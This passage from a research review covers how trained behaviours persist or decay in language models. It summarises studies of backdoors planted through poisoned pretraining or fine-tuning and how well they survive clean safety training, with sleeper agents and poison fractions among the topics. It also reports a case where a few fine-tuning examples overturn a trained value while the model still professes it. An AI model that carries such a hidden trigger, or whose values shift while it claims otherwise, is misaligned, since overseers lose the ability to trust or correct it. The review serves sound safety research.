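The researchers found a similar sequence with real languages. They pretrained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily if it returned afterwards. In larger models that write code, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this gap between the loss of a behaviour and the deterioration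 of its representation appeared only in some cases.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had earlier described the first stage of this process in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They found that fine-tuning usually leaves an old ability in place and adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could bring the ability back.

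A developer who fine-tunes a model to stop it using a dangerous ability has therefore probably only suppressed that ability. Much longer training might eventually erode it through random drift, but the drift would also erode useful abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

### Backdoors after clean training

Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it rarely shows the model a better response to that trigger, and we would expect backdoors to decay slowly. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted did weaken slowly, over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, or about 1.7 million examples. It decayed at different speeds across the three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, but the researchers declined to generalise from three cases.

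The form of the poisoned examples may also affect how long a backdoor lasts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that backdoors lasted longer or shorter depending on which model had written the poisoned examples, although the choice of model made no difference to whether the agents learned the backdoor. The paper describes this link as a tendency because it compared only a few such models.

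The same study planted several backdoors in one agent and then trained it to ignore one of the triggers. This also removed the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases, although at least one survived at full strength. Backdoors with different triggers may therefore share much of the mechanism behind the bad behaviour, so training data that counters one can weaken the others.

Hu and colleagues followed backdoors from pretraining through three stages of clean post-training. In the strongest configuration, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the planted command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

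These figures are incomplete evidence that the backdoor persists. The researchers could not measure it properly before supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much of it that stage removed. The measure could also miss some weakening, because it counts a prompt as a success if even one of 32 attempts succeeds. If the chance of success per attempt fell from 20% to 10% on every prompt, the measured rate would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%.

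The backdoor was much less effective with less poison. In one run, poison made up 0.0005% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 tokens, and the finished agent obeyed the trigger on only 1.4% of prompts. Those 500,000 tokens are slightly more than the 420,000 that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any post-training, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The planted behaviours also differed, and Hu and colleagues used a weaker configuration for these runs, with a success rate of only 20% even with 200 times as much poison. Chance also played a part, since a run with twenty times as much poison had a success rate of 0.8%, lower than the 1.4% with the smallest amount.

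In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. Hu and colleagues' larger agents had higher success rates, which may suggest that the same is true of backdoors planted in pretraining.

### Losing a rule while the evidence continues

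A model can also lose a behaviour that its training data still supports. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether they matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", for example, a model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". One model did this on 94% of new test items by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500.

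The training mix had not changed. The model first learned to choose the pronoun based on the name, but "he" was more common overall, and its preference for "he" gradually outweighed the effect of the name. The model still got every item right when the name was a boy's, so it had not forgotten how such sentences work.

Simple children's stories contain far more examples of "she" after a girl's name than web text does. The rule survived in all nine runs of models trained on the stories and in none of the runs on web text. The two kinds of text differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories to test whether these examples caused the difference in survival.

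One of these edits involved the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. It changed some correct uses of "an" to "a" and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how many correct examples remained for each incorrect one, and how often the finished models chose "an" before a vowel sound.

| Correct examples per incorrect one | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 23.4 | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
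| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the balance between the right form and the competing form decides whether a small model keeps a rule. Li and Sreedhar predicted which rules would survive before running the experiments, but they failed to predict exactly how much support a rule needs.

They also report that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. They added sentences with girls' names followed by "she" to the web text, at up to three times the density that had sustained the rule in the stories, but none of the models recovered it. At the density found in the stories, the added names appeared with "she" thousands of times as often as with "he", so the models did not fail because they saw those names with "he" too often.

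The design may partly explain the asymmetry, because adding sentences did not exactly reverse the earlier edit. To destroy the pronoun rule, the researchers had changed "she" to "he" after the girls' names already in the stories. To restore it, they added new sentences to a different kind of text and used names that did not appear in the test. A model could learn that those names go with "she" without learning anything about "Sue". A closer reversal would be to change "he" back to "she" in the edited stories partway through training and check whether the rule returned.

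Larger models may not have this problem. In the smaller public Pythia models, the same rule appeared early and then collapsed, but this no longer happened by 410 million parameters. A safety behaviour that is rare in the training data and competes with a much more common response could still be at risk, but nobody has tested this in larger models by editing their data.

### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

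Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, which has led some researchers to suspect that models tend to return to what they learned first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data at once. In their theory, when a little new data arrives, the fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

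change in fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data gets worse 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, one stiff and one weak, where the weak one does nearly all the stretching.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe answers. The early decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

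Examples to which a model assigns very low probability produce large training steps, which is enough to explain a fast early decline. But this can't explain why the models with more safety training ended up *less* safe. In a simple model with two possible replies, extra safe examples would always leave the model at least slightly safer than it would have been without them.

The theory doesn't account for the order of training, because it assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually contains no pretraining text, so the loss doesn't reward the model for returning to its earlier behaviour. In Luo and colleagues' models, the weights kept moving further from their pretrained values as fine-tuning continued.

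A simpler explanation is that the model can still produce unsafe responses it learned in pretraining, as seems to be the case when training on a few examples removes refusals. On this view, a model returns to its old behaviour when the new data resembles that behaviour or weakens whatever was suppressing it.

### When should safety data enter training?

If behaviours from pretraining are hard to remove, developers could add safety data to pretraining as well. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of one model's pretraining data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave all their models the same post-training, including 150,000 safety examples, and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in various scenarios.

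Under a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of training before post-training still gave most of the benefit.

A model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AI systems chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% against 45%), but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned it clearly.

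In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. The safety data included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. Before introducing it, they trained the models only on text rated safe.

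The researchers later fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the model whose safety data had started 20% of the way through training was the safest. When generation dropped continuations that the model marked as likely to be harmful, starting the safety data at the beginning worked best. That method depends on the model recognising harmful text, and models whose safety data started earlier separated harmful from safe text more clearly in their internal activity.

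In all these runs, the safety data continued to the end of pretraining once it had started, so the study can't show how well behaviour learned early lasts after the data stops. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data. But more data did not always make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

Later data can also undo a much larger amount of earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They did this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was always the most profitable one. When the charter and profit conflicted in a later test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

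The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the profitable choice broke the charter and the response chose profit. After this fine-tuning, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The 164 examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, so the midtraining data about the charter was more than 2,000 times as large.

Only 2% of the examples could distinguish the charter from profit, and all of them favoured profit. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well. After training, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

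This may also explain why the good behaviour in Tice and colleagues' study lasted. Their extra documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training therefore gave the model few examples that contradicted what it had learned from the extra documents.

### Early, total and continued exposure

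Early exposure is the least supported explanation of why a behaviour persists. In one attempt to restore the pronoun rule, Li and Sreedhar added all the extra sentences before the point where the rule usually collapsed. One of the three models kept the rule while the sentences continued, but lost it once they stopped. The other two did not recover it either. Tice and colleagues succeeded with documents added late in training, which also counts against the idea that a behaviour must be introduced early to last.

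Greater total exposure seems to help a behaviour survive when later training has little to do with it. In Hu and colleagues' weaker configuration, the backdoor was much more common in the finished agent when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data than when it made up 0.01% or less. But a large total does little to protect a behaviour when later training directly contradicts it, as the 164 examples show.

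The evidence better supports continued exposure, although the right examples have to be common enough relative to competing ones. The model lost the rule of using "she" after girls' names even though the web text contained examples of it throughout. For a developer who wants to keep a model's refusals, the total number of refusals in training therefore matters less than how dangerous requests are answered in the later data. Harmless data can also weaken refusals.

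It remains unclear whether continued examples make a behaviour more durable or only maintain it while they last. Researchers could test this by training several models on the same set of refusals, placed early, late or evenly throughout, and then training them all on the same data without any refusals. If continued examples only maintain the behaviour, the models that saw refusals throughout should stop refusing as quickly as those that saw them only late.
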